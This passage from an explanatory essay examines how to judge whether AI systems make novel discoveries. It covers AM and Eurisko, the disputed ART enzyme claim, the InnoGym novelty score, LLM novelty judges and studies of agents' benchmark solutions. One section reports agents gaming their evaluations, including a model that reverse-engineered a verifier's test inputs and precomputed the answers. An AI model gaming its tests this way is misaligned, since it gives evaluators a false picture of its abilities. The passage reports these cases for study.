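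That is a fair defense of BACON as a model of one step. But if four out of 14 people can take that step in a laboratory, it can't be the main thing that distinguished Kepler from other astronomers. The participants were given the same prepared table, so the experiment can't show how hard it was to prepare.

### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the mid-1970s, started from elementary ideas about sets and lists rather than a table of data. It had many heuristics, or rules of thumb, some for suggesting what to investigate next and others for rating how interesting a new concept was. AM produced the natural numbers, multiplication, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

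Other researchers found it hard to tell where AM's success came from. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". The success was remarkable if the heuristics were general, but it was partly Lenat's own if he had written some of them with number theory in mind, perhaps without intending to. Lenat strongly agreed with the moral of the critique and admitted some sloppiness in his description of the program, though he rejected some of the detailed objections.

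Lenat himself co-wrote the most damaging analysis of AM, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, with Brown. They traced much of AM's success to the programming language Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by changing the code slightly. For example, a function can test whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items, then applying the same test to the rest of each list. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a function that tests only whether the lists have the same length, which leads easily to the idea of number.

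Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to a mathematical function written in it often produce another meaningful function. Lenat had chosen the language for ordinary reasons, and it happened to suit mathematics well.

The next program, Eurisko, showed how much this had mattered. In *EURISKO*, Lenat blamed AM's "ultimate failure" on its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Eurisko was supposed to discover heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts. This worked badly at first, because a small random change to a heuristic's Lisp code usually breaks it. Lenat and Brown made progress after they redesigned how the program stored heuristics, so that small changes again produced meaningful ones.

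Eurisko's most famous result was a fleet for a science fiction war game, which won a national tournament in 1981. Its ships were smaller and far more numerous than those in the human players' fleets. No player seems to have entered anything like it before, so it was probably new in history as well as to the program. It was still exploratory, because the rules of the game were fixed. Lenat had gone through the program's output about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics that looked bad and rewarding ones that looked good. He gave himself roughly 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

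In AM's defense, mathematicians also rely heavily on notation that others designed, and we don't give them less credit for it. But mathematicians have also invented notation when the old notation was inadequate, which AM couldn't do. It gradually stopped making discoveries as it moved away from the concepts that Lisp and the original heuristics suited. On balance the critics were right about AM, but their argument takes away only part of the credit. Lisp made good concepts common among the possible changes, but the program still had to select them.

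Nobody did the experiments that would show how much credit AM still deserves. Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, called AM a success in its behavior but a methodological failure, because no follow-up studies established why it worked. Researchers could have removed groups of heuristics one at a time, or rewritten the concepts in a less convenient language, and checked whether AM still produced the concept of prime numbers.

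### The disputed enzyme system

AM and BACON couldn't have copied their answers from existing text. This is much harder to rule out with a language model, and it became the subject of a public dispute in autumn 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

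The search began with one prompt asking for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme gene in a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Zhang says the agent then compared the system with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the case on for human review.

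The repeats resemble CRISPR, which scientists also first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic calls the new system ART. Human scientists tested it in the laboratory and found that the repeats produced a set of short RNA molecules during infection. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and no one has shown that it can edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. A New York Times story, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude. The team came across the enzymes in 2022 but had published nothing about them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme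 Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre told the Times "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago" and said the shared information might have helped train later models.

In October, Mestre told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and said he couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

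Anthropic told the Times that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It also said that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

Anthropic and Mestre hardly contradict each other about who was first, because Anthropic's statement is about published work and Mestre's is about unpublished work. If "new in history" means that nobody had noticed the pattern before, ART was not new, provided Mestre's account is accurate. If it means that nobody had published the pattern before, which is how science usually assigns credit, ART was new as far as anyone has shown. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so it claims as new only the repeats and the partner gene beside the enzyme.

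Their main disagreement is over whether the finding was new to Claude. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), Mestre asks whether the AI reached the result by its own reasoning or the team's work partly guided it. Anthropic's denial, if correct, rules out training on the team's conversations, but not hints from people who had heard of the systems. Some biologists had. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems."

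Accounts of the human contribution differ too. Anthropic's announcement limits it to the prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". As Bot Mutiny points out, the technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". These accounts are compatible if the search found the pattern and the second phase produced the fuller description of it.

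The five levels classify methods, so none of them fits this finding well, which may be new even though the method was not. Biologists have long looked for new systems by examining the DNA around interesting genes, and the agents did this on a very large scale. Their search was exploratory in Boden's sense, like BACON's, but the space was far larger and messier, and people did far less to prepare it.

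Many biologists would also say that the important part, working out what the cluster does, is still missing. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarizes a widely shared post arguing that this is the real discovery, and that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The agents did decide which of thousands of oddities deserved attention, which takes some research judgement. How good that judgement was depends partly on the other 19 reports.

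### Rediscovery as evidence of ability

Suppose Mestre's team did find the pattern first, and nothing of their work reached Claude. The finding would be less valuable to biology, but it might be just as good as evidence about Claude. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The agent reached a result that people had already reached.
2. The result took research the first time.
3. The answer was not within the agent's reach.
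4. People did not do the hard part when they set up the task.
5. Whoever reaches such a result under these conditions has some of the ability that research requires.

If all five are true, the agent has some research ability although its result is not new.

Premise 5 is very plausible, because somebody else's unpublished work can't affect what an agent is able to do. Newton worked out calculus before Leibniz, but nobody thinks less of Leibniz as a mathematician for being second. The sixteen-year-old who finds the slope of a curve today differs from Leibniz because a teacher supplied the method, so that case fails premise 3. The main exception to premise 5 is luck. A system that produces thousands of guesses may hit on a known result by accident, and readers are likely to notice the hits because they recognize them.

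Premise 1 requires a judgment about what counts as the same result. BACON found Kepler's formula but had no representation of planets. AM produced a statement that a reader who knew number theory could recognize as Goldbach's conjecture. Premise 2 can also fail, since some published results were easy and had not been found earlier only because no one had looked.

BACON fully satisfies premise 3 but fails premise 4. AM does somewhat better on premise 4 because nobody gave it a table, but people had already done part of the job by supplying its language and heuristics. Language-model agents tend to have the opposite problem. They can start from one sentence and a raw database, with little preparation by people, but it is hard to show that the answer was out of reach.

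An answer can also be "within reach" to different degrees. The training data may contain it word for word, paraphrased, or only in pieces. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* discusses a system that proposed a hypothesis about how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread by hijacking viruses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had already made the discovery but had not yet published it, so the full answer was out of reach. But the system had a 2023 paper by the same group, which reported an important part of the answer, that these pieces of DNA take the tails of viruses. The rediscovery is therefore evidence that the system can finish a partly solved problem, which is a real research skill but a smaller one than solving the whole problem.

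Historical novelty therefore matters even to someone who cares only about ability. If nobody has had an idea before, it can't have been in the training data, so premise 3 holds for the idea as a whole. Unpublished work weakens this guarantee, because a result that appears in no journal can still have passed through a company's servers.

Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of having seen Newton's manuscripts. Leibniz had seen some of them in 1676, but his dated notes show that he had worked out the main ideas of calculus the year before. An agent's log can provide some of the same kind of evidence, since it records what the agent read and tried during the run, but it doesn't record what went into the model's training.

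Two groups would be unlikely to match on the enzyme system by pure chance, because 20 random picks from the 3,500 candidates would include any particular one only about 0.6% of the time. But the agents were looking for oddities, as biologists do, and since CRISPR, biologists have known to look out for a long row of regular repeats next to an unusual gene. The agent wrote that it could see the pattern "by eye". The two groups could therefore have found the same thing without a leak. The finding is also weaker evidence of exceptional ability, because many systems could have found a pattern that is easy to see once you look there.

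Anthropic could help settle the matter by giving the same prompt and database to a model whose training cutoff came before the Copenhagen team noticed the repeats. If that model also picked out ART, the team's conversations could not have been the source. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be worse at the search.

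## Scoring the novelty of a solution

Biologists, reporters and Anthropic argued over whether a single enzyme system was new and never fully agreed. A benchmark with dozens of solutions needs a faster way to judge novelty, so researchers have tried to express it as a number. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a number precisely and uses it to score agents.

### Distance from what is known

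InnoGym treats a task as four things:

- *P*, the problem, which includes the instructions, the data and the rules. The agent sees only part of it.
- *S*, the solution space, which contains every program or other answer that an agent could submit.
- *V*, the performance measure, which gives each solution a score.
- *D*, the distance, which measures how differently two solutions work.

The score of a solution *s* is V(s) = C(s) · R(s). C(s) is 1 if the solution is valid, meaning that it runs and obeys the rules, and 0 if it isn't. R(s) measures how good a valid solution is. The benchmark then computes a gain G and a novelty N:

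G(s) = V(s) − V*

N(s) = C(s) · min D(s, h)

V* is the best score of any known solution, and the minimum is over all known solutions *h*. N uses the smallest distance rather than the average because a method that closely resembles even one known solution is not new, however much it differs from the others.

Two AI systems measure the distance between two solutions. OpenAI's Codex reads the code of each solution and writes a summary and an outline of the algorithm, which removes differences in variable names and file layout. GPT-5 then compares the two descriptions on six aspects of the method and rates each aspect from 0 (essentially the same) to 4 (a completely different approach). Zhang and colleagues rescale the total, at most 24 points, to run from 0 to 100, so each rating point adds about 4.2 to the final score.

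They distinguish three kinds of innovation. A breakthrough has both high gain and high novelty. A performance innovation has high gain but low novelty, as when someone refines an existing method until it beats the record. A conceptual innovation matches the best known score by a very different method. Everything else counts as unsuccessful exploration, including a highly novel solution that performs much worse than the known ones. The definitions set no thresholds for high gain or high novelty.

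### What one missing solution does to the score

Suppose the best known program for landing the spacecraft succeeds in 80% of test flights, a score of 0.80, and an agent's new program scores 0.82. There are three known solutions, and their distances from the new program are 70, 35 and 60. (These are round numbers, since real distances move in steps of 4.2.) The program is valid, so

G = 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02

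N = 1 × min(70, 35, 60) = 35

The agent has apparently made a small improvement with a moderately new method. Then somebody remembers an old student project that scored 0.78 and worked in almost the same way, at a distance of 5:

N = 1 × min(70, 35, 60, 5) = 5

The gain is still 0.02 because the student project doesn't beat 0.80, but the novelty score has dropped sharply even though the agent's program is the same.

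Adding a known solution to the list used for comparison can lower N but never raise it. N is therefore an upper limit on how far a solution is from everything people have done, and its accuracy depends on how complete the list is.

InnoGym's lists are short, with between one and seven solutions per task. Three people searched independently for solutions to each task, which helps, but they kept only those whose code ran and came close to its reported score, because they needed reliable scores to compute G. A method published without working code is therefore missing from the list, and an agent that recalled it from the paper would look original. N is meant to measure novelty in history, in Boden's sense, but a high value doesn't rule out recall.

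### Strange failures and small improvements

Zhang and colleagues began with 197 candidate tasks, mostly from competitions held between 2018 and 2024, and kept 18, all with known solutions that leave room for improvement. They left out unsolved problems because they couldn't check the answers reliably. The formula also wouldn't work for them, since it gives infinite novelty to any valid solution when none is known.

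They ran DeepSeek-V3.1 on ten of the tasks in three scaffolds, with up to 12 hours per run, and reported the best of three runs. No agent beat the best known solution on any task, and on two tasks no agent submitted anything valid. The closest attempt, at packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, fell 0.008 short of the best known total of 2.635, with a novelty of 25. DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from 2025, so these results are more useful for judging the measure than for judging current agents.

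The highest novelty score, 83, went to a program for classifying images of cells. On the task itself, the program scored 0.09, while the best known solution scores 99.76. The formula still gave the program full credit for being different because it was valid. The known solutions differ from one another by 63 on average, so the program was further from all of them than they typically are from each other. A task has many more bad solutions than good ones, and most of the bad ones are very different from anything published.

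Zhang and colleagues anticipate this objection. They treat novelty as meaningful only when the solution also performs well, so their scheme would class the cell program as unsuccessful exploration. This answers the objection as long as readers look at both novelty and performance. It helps less with the average novelty they also report for each scaffold, because that average includes the failures.

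The opposite problem is harder to fix. An agent that completely changes one aspect of a known method and leaves the other five alone gets at most 4 points out of 24, a novelty of 16.7. Every valid solution in the main results scored higher than that, including the cell program. In the spacecraft lander, replacing the average score b with a predicted score might greatly improve training, but it would probably earn less novelty than a program that had learned nothing. InnoGym could still classify it as a performance innovation because of the gain, but N couldn't show whether the change was a small, important idea or a lucky choice of settings.

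An agent can also raise its novelty score without having better ideas. When the researchers told one agent to prioritize innovation on three tasks, its performance fell on all three. Its novelty score rose from 33 to 58 on circle packing and slightly on another task, but fell from 71 to 50 on the third. Making the model choose its words more randomly also raised the score, so the score can't by itself measure the ability to invent.

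The distance measure passed some small checks. Across 50 sets of programs, it gave an average distance of 1 to programs that differed only superficially, such as in variable names, and 9.75 to programs that solved the same problem with a different algorithm or implementation. It also agreed with experts in three research fields about which of two methods was further from a third. In one field, though, it gave distances of 50 and 54 where the expert gave 42 and 67. The gap between scores of 5 and 35 therefore probably reflects a real difference in distance, but the gap between 50 and 54 may not.

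### Measures that overlook a copy

Most tests of a novelty measure compare it with human opinion. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, instead set out rules that any reasonable measure should obey. They take a paper and a pool of other papers, change the pool, and check whether the paper's novelty score moves in the right direction. For instance, adding an exact copy of the paper to the pool should lower its score.

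The first version of the study had eight axioms and tested four measures on 1,000 papers about AI. The measures turn each paper's title or abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. They score a paper by how far it is from the others or how crowded its neighborhood is. The table gives, for three of the measures, the percentage of papers whose score changed as the axiom requires. It has nine rows because two test the same axiom, about claims that are already known.

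| Change to the pool | The score should | RND | Yin | SemNovel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | Fall | 99 | 100 | 44 |
| Add a paraphrase of it | Fall | 97 | 99 | 41 |
| Add one sentence of its abstract to a similar paper | Fall | 73 | 74 | 49 |
| Add one sentence at a time, then two, then four | Fall further each time | 6 | 31 | 14 |
| Use papers from a distant field | Rise | 99 | 100 | 31 |
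| Remove the papers it cites | Rise | 79 | 59 | 43 |
| Keep only the papers it cites | Be lower than without them | 98 | 59 | 97 |
| Keep only the oldest papers | Rise | 48 | 94 | 0 |
| Use papers published later | Fall | 44 | 11 | 100 |

No measure satisfies every axiom. RND has the best average, 71.5%, and SemNovel has the worst, 46.5%. The fourth measure, FastTextLOF, uses only titles and averages 51.1%.

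The fourth row matters most for judging agents, because many of their solutions may be assemblies of known parts. A measure that doesn't distinguish an abstract with one already known sentence from an abstract with four can't measure how much of a method others have published. Liu and Zhai accept that a new combination can be novel. Their axiom requires only that a paper count as less novel when more of its claims are already known.

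Later papers need not have absorbed a paper's ideas, which could make the last row an unfair test. In a revised version of the study, Liu and Zhai found that only 22% of the papers were cited by any of the later papers they used. Even on those 22%, the measures did no better than chance when the comparison was with the newest of the earlier papers.

Because the measures fail in different cases, Liu and Zhai tried combining them. One fixed set of weights raised the average from 71.5% to 75.8%. A different set for each axiom raised it to 90.1%, but this shows only that the measures contain complementary information. Someone scoring a new paper needs one number and can't choose different weights for each axiom. The usable gain is therefore about four points, and the fixed combination still passed only 24% of the time on later papers.

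The revised version groups the axioms under redundancy, relevance and time, and covers ten systems, some of which use language models. Liu and Zhai also collected real cases like the forgotten student project, using 197 from conference reviews in which a reviewer had said that a paper wasn't new and named the earlier work. Taking that work into account should lower the paper's novelty score. RND's score fell in 34% of cases and Yin's in 25%. The score from NovaScore, which uses a language model to compare individual claims, fell in 24% of cases and rose in another 24%.

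A system called RAG-Novelty gives a language model a paper's abstract, along with the average similarity and date of the closest papers in the pool, and asks for a novelty score from 1 to 10. Its scores agreed well with those of human reviewers, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement). But when Liu and Zhai replaced the information about similar papers with information retrieved for a different paper, the correlation barely changed, at 0.68. When they added an exact copy of the paper to the pool, the score fell only 28% of the time.

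RAG-Novelty apparently matches the reviewers without comparing the paper with anything. The reviewers' scores help explain how, since the conference accepted 88 of 100 papers they rated high for technical novelty and one of 100 they rated low. A model that recognizes good papers can therefore predict which ones reviewers will call novel. Agreement with reviewers is weak evidence that a judge measures novelty, which matters for any benchmark that takes its correct answers from reviews.

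### Language models as judges

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built the RINoBench benchmark from 1,381 research ideas in papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They converted the reviewers' novelty ratings to a scale from 1, for an idea that already exists in every respect, to 5, for a highly novel one. A score of 3 covers ideas that combine known approaches in new ways. Seven models read each idea with the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average, then gave a score and their reasons.

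GPT-5 explained its scores well. It mentioned about 90% of what the reviewers had identified as already known and 86% of what they had identified as new, and it made almost nothing up. GPT-4.1 made this comparison, so the figures depend on its judgment. The scores themselves were poor for every model. The main measure, macro-F1, is highest when a model finds all the ideas that deserve each score and includes no others. It runs from 0 to 100 and gives the five possible scores equal weight. GPT-5 did best, with 17.2, but choosing scores at random would get about 18.5 on the same test set. No model correctly gave an idea a 1, and most of their scores were 3s and 4s.

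GPT-5's novelty scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while a judge who gave every idea a 3 without reading any of them would be off by 0.86. Schopf and Färber are therefore too generous when they conclude, from average errors of only about one point, that the models' views of novelty are imprecise rather than fundamentally different from people's.

The problem has persisted in newer models. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models on RINoBench, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the best scored 17.1. The answer key may partly explain the low scores, because it averages several reviewers' ratings on two kinds of novelty and then sorts the averages into five bins.

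*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) set an easier test, in which six models classified ideas as novel or not. It used only papers whose reviewers agreed about originality and whose overall ratings were near the top or bottom of the conference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.7, while guessing would score no more than about 50. So models can often separate the extremes. But the novel papers were also the most highly rated, so the models may partly have been detecting quality, as RAG-Novelty seems to do.

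A more serious problem is that the verdicts depend on the wording of the request. In another part of the study, the judge had to choose the more novel of two ideas. Telling it that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its choice on more than half of the pairs and its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. This wording raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's. The reversals reveal errors even if the answer key is wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

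A model that judges AI-written ideas may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote them. Models were less accurate at comparing two ideas when one of them came from a model. To check the answer key, Sternlicht and colleagues had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs of one human and one AI-written idea, without knowing which was which. The pairs included 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time and called none of the AI-written ones novel.

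InnoGym gives GPT-5 a new method and an earlier one and asks how they differ, which is easier than judging novelty in general because GPT-5 doesn't have to know the literature. The resulting distances are more trustworthy than a general verdict of "novel", but whoever compiles the list of earlier solutions still has to find the closest one.

### Finding the earlier source

People also miss earlier work unless they look for it. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than those by human researchers. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that each document copied somebody's idea and to find the source.

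Gupta and Pruthi had experts examine 50 AI-written documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them for the study using Si and colleagues' software, and the other 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to showcase their systems. In 14% of the documents, the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. In another 10%, much of the method combined two or three earlier papers. None of these documents credited its sources. These figures include only cases that the source papers' authors confirmed. Including cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors raises the total from 24% to 36%.

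One of the published examples was a proposal to build a "resonance graph" to measure how uncertain a language model is. Si and colleagues' reviewers hadn't noticed that an earlier paper described the same technique and called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix.

The documents that mixed two or three papers recombined existing work without giving credit. Gupta and Pruthi count them as plagiarism, but on RINoBench's scale a new combination of known approaches earns 3 out of 5. The same proposal could therefore count as copied in one study and as somewhat novel in the other.

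We don't know how unusual a rate of 24% is, because the experts didn't examine any human-written proposals with the same suspicion. Telling people to expect copying may also lead them to see it. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity rating by at least two points on a five-point scale. The final figures include those corrections, so the confirmed cases are fairly reliable, but they come from a 2024 model.

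Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detection. They had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals, then asked two models to spot the copying under different conditions:

| What the judge had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

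GPT-4o may have an advantage in the last row because it wrote the disguised versions. The models usually recognized a copy when they had the source, and most failures came from not finding the source. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar found none of the sources in a sample of 36.

Letting the judge search the literature has so far helped only a little. Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges five related abstracts for each idea. GPT-5.4's score on human-written ideas rose from 66.6 to 72.6, while Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed, from 80.5 to 80.2. The five abstracts may not include the decisive paper, and RAG-Novelty shows that a judge can also fail to use the information it has about similar papers. Longer reasoning had mixed effects. Two systems built to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary model with a simple prompt.

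The other remedy is for people to check every positive result, as Gupta and Pruthi did by contacting each suspected source's authors. This is slow: the professor in Sternlicht and colleagues' study needed about five hours for 30 pairs. But if agents rarely produce solutions that seem new, evaluators can have an expert look for a predecessor of each one. The expert should assume that one exists, because reviewers who didn't assume this missed the resonance graph.

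Evaluators who recheck only the solutions that the automatic judge called new will miss any new method it wrongly called familiar. A single earlier source proves that a solution isn't new, but a failed search only makes novelty more likely. Evaluators should therefore publish the closest known solution with each novelty score and explain how they searched for it, so that anyone who knows of a closer one can correct the score.

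## What agents' best solutions are made of

Finding the closest earlier solution can show that a program isn't new, but it doesn't explain how the agent reached a high score. Two groups of researchers have analyzed hundreds of high-scoring solutions to find out. In both studies, agents mostly used known techniques, and in one, so did human experts working on the same tasks.

### Layers of known techniques

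*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks that involved training models, speeding up software, solving puzzles or programming graphics processors. Each task starts with a program that works but is deliberately poor, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A verifier scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution.

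Seven models each attempted every task three times in June and early July 2026, for a total of 756 runs: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0. All of them used the Claude Code scaffold. Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739, and DeepSeek had the lowest, 0.502, a gap of 0.237. The gap falls to 0.122 when only the best of each model's three runs is counted, so weaker models can often find a good solution but do so less reliably.

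Li and colleagues then examined the best of the three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted each solution into one of eight categories, using the code changes, the version history and the agent's journal.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Tuning | Changing the learning rate and image size when training a model to draw in a certain style |
| Data or training signal | Adding two more datasets and giving partial credit for nearly correct answers |
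| Swapping in a textbook method | Giving a search engine an index that lists the documents containing each word |
| Stacking known techniques | The same index, plus about a dozen standard ways to speed it up |
| Searching, then writing in the answer | Running a program to find the best list of changes, then putting the list into the code |
| Exploiting the evaluation | Working out the test inputs in advance and preparing the answers |
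| Novel approach | A core idea outside the usual methods for the task |
| Other | A crashed or unfinished solution |

Stacking was the largest category for every model and accounted for 111 solutions, or 44.0%. A score can't show what a solution consists of. For example, two runs on the search engine both got full marks. In one, GPT-5.5 put in the standard index and made few other changes. In the other, Opus 4.7 put in the same index and then spent more than 20 rounds adding known improvements.

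Sixteen solutions, or 6.3%, exploited the evaluation, and GPT-5.5 produced half of them. One task was to count, as fast as possible, the single-character edits separating the two texts in each of a million pairs. In one run, Opus 4.7 worked out how the verifier generated its random pairs, computed every answer during the warm-up, and looked the answers up once timing began. This solution also got full marks, although the program would be no faster on other text.

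Only three solutions, or 1.2%, counted as novel.

### The three novel solutions

GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares two numbers without spare bits for scratch work. It used Fredkin gates, which swap two bits when a third bit is 1, to split up the inputs and later restore them. It combined this use of Fredkin gates with algebraic normal form, a standard way of writing logical functions using only AND and exclusive-or.

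Kimi had to train a model to predict the next frame of a video. It had the model estimate how each part of the picture was moving, shift the previous frame accordingly, and correct the remaining errors, rather than generate the whole frame.

LongCat's task was to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few of its stored bits as possible. The usual method ranks the bits by how much damage flipping each would do. LongCat instead looked for a bottleneck in the network's design and found a few critical bits in the layers that rescale signals.

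Li and colleagues call these solutions reframings because all the parts were familiar. The agent noticed something about the problem that made an unusual use of them worthwhile. Reframing involves more than stacking known parts, since it requires seeing that the problem can be posed differently.

The count of three depends on how strictly we define novelty. The judge's instructions defined a novel approach as one outside the task's usual methods. If an approach had to be new to the world, the count could be zero. Kimi's idea, for example, was at most a transfer from a neighboring field, since video compression has long worked by predicting motion and storing a correction.

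The count could also be too low. The judge was instructed to choose an ordinary category when in doubt, and people reviewed only the solutions it had marked as possibly novel. The instructions may also have favored LongCat's solution over equally original ideas on other tasks, because they included a similar solution as an example of reframing. In that example, a bit-flipping attack becomes a search for the one weight whose loss would make the network collapse.

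None of the three novel solutions came from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the models with the two highest best-of-three scores. This is weak evidence that originality and performance are unrelated. If all seven models had been equally likely to produce each novel solution, there would still have been a 36% chance that those two produced none of them.

### The same tasks for models and experts

Unlike Li and colleagues, Jaffe and Sherburn had a set of human solutions to sort in the same way, because 24 experts attempted the TasteVal tasks under nearly the same conditions as the models. The experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature before starting. They couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments.

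Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between a Researcher, who designs the experiments, and a Coder, which programs them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. One monitoring model rejects the Researcher's descriptions if they are too vague or tell the Coder how to program, and another rejects the Coder's reports if they contain advice or hidden test scores. This prevents the Researcher from gaining from better programming and the Coder from contributing research ideas.

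Separating the two roles doesn't seem to hide much ability. Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.80 when it did both roles as a single agent and 0.84 in the split setup.

The eight tasks are unpublished, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe another that they left out of the benchmark. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small model. The score gives every language equal weight, but the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to work out how to recognize good text and how often to repeat the Zulu text.

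Each run has 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. They count all 40 hours for the weaker run, but for the stronger run they count only the time it took to first reach that score.

Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours of computing. A model that reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5 has a compute multiplier of 40/20 = 2, because it needed half the computing time to match the expert. A weaker model that finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, a score the expert reached after 10 hours, has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so 4 and 0.25 average to 1.

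This calculation doesn't count how far ahead a model finishes once it overtakes the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure recent models against Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human units.

| | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
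| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The intervals around these numbers are wide, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the value for any one model. But the human standard is demanding, because it is the best of about three expert attempts on each task, while a model's result is the average of up to six runs. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt. The two models at the bottom of the table were among the strongest in Li and colleagues' study, so the agents tested there were well below the current best.

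Opus 5.5 was much faster than the best expert, but its final score was only 14% higher on a scale that starts at a deliberately weak solution. Leading models' final scores have doubled steadily, about every 14.6 months, without the sharp acceleration in the compute multiplier that began in December 2025. The recent gains have therefore come more from reaching good results quickly than from much better final results.

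The models had a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. In a second version of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation data and all scores and told the Researcher only that a hidden measure existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057.

With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. No expert attempted this version, so the models are compared with people who could see their scores, which understates how the models would do against people who couldn't. In almost every run, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data was, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. Building tests is still better than what many agents did in RECLAIM, where they rebuilt a method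 without checking it.

### What agents and experts submitted

Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted solutions by their content. They took 540 submissions that models had marked as final, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature for the source of each part.

| Label | Meaning | In the spacecraft project | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with other settings | A smaller step size | 20% |
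| Composed | Joins published parts, each used essentially as published, in a combination nobody has published | The usual learner with a training schedule from another paper | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published part | A published schedule, rebuilt to choose each starting position from the last crash | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one structural part that is not in the literature | A new way of learning from crashes | 0% |

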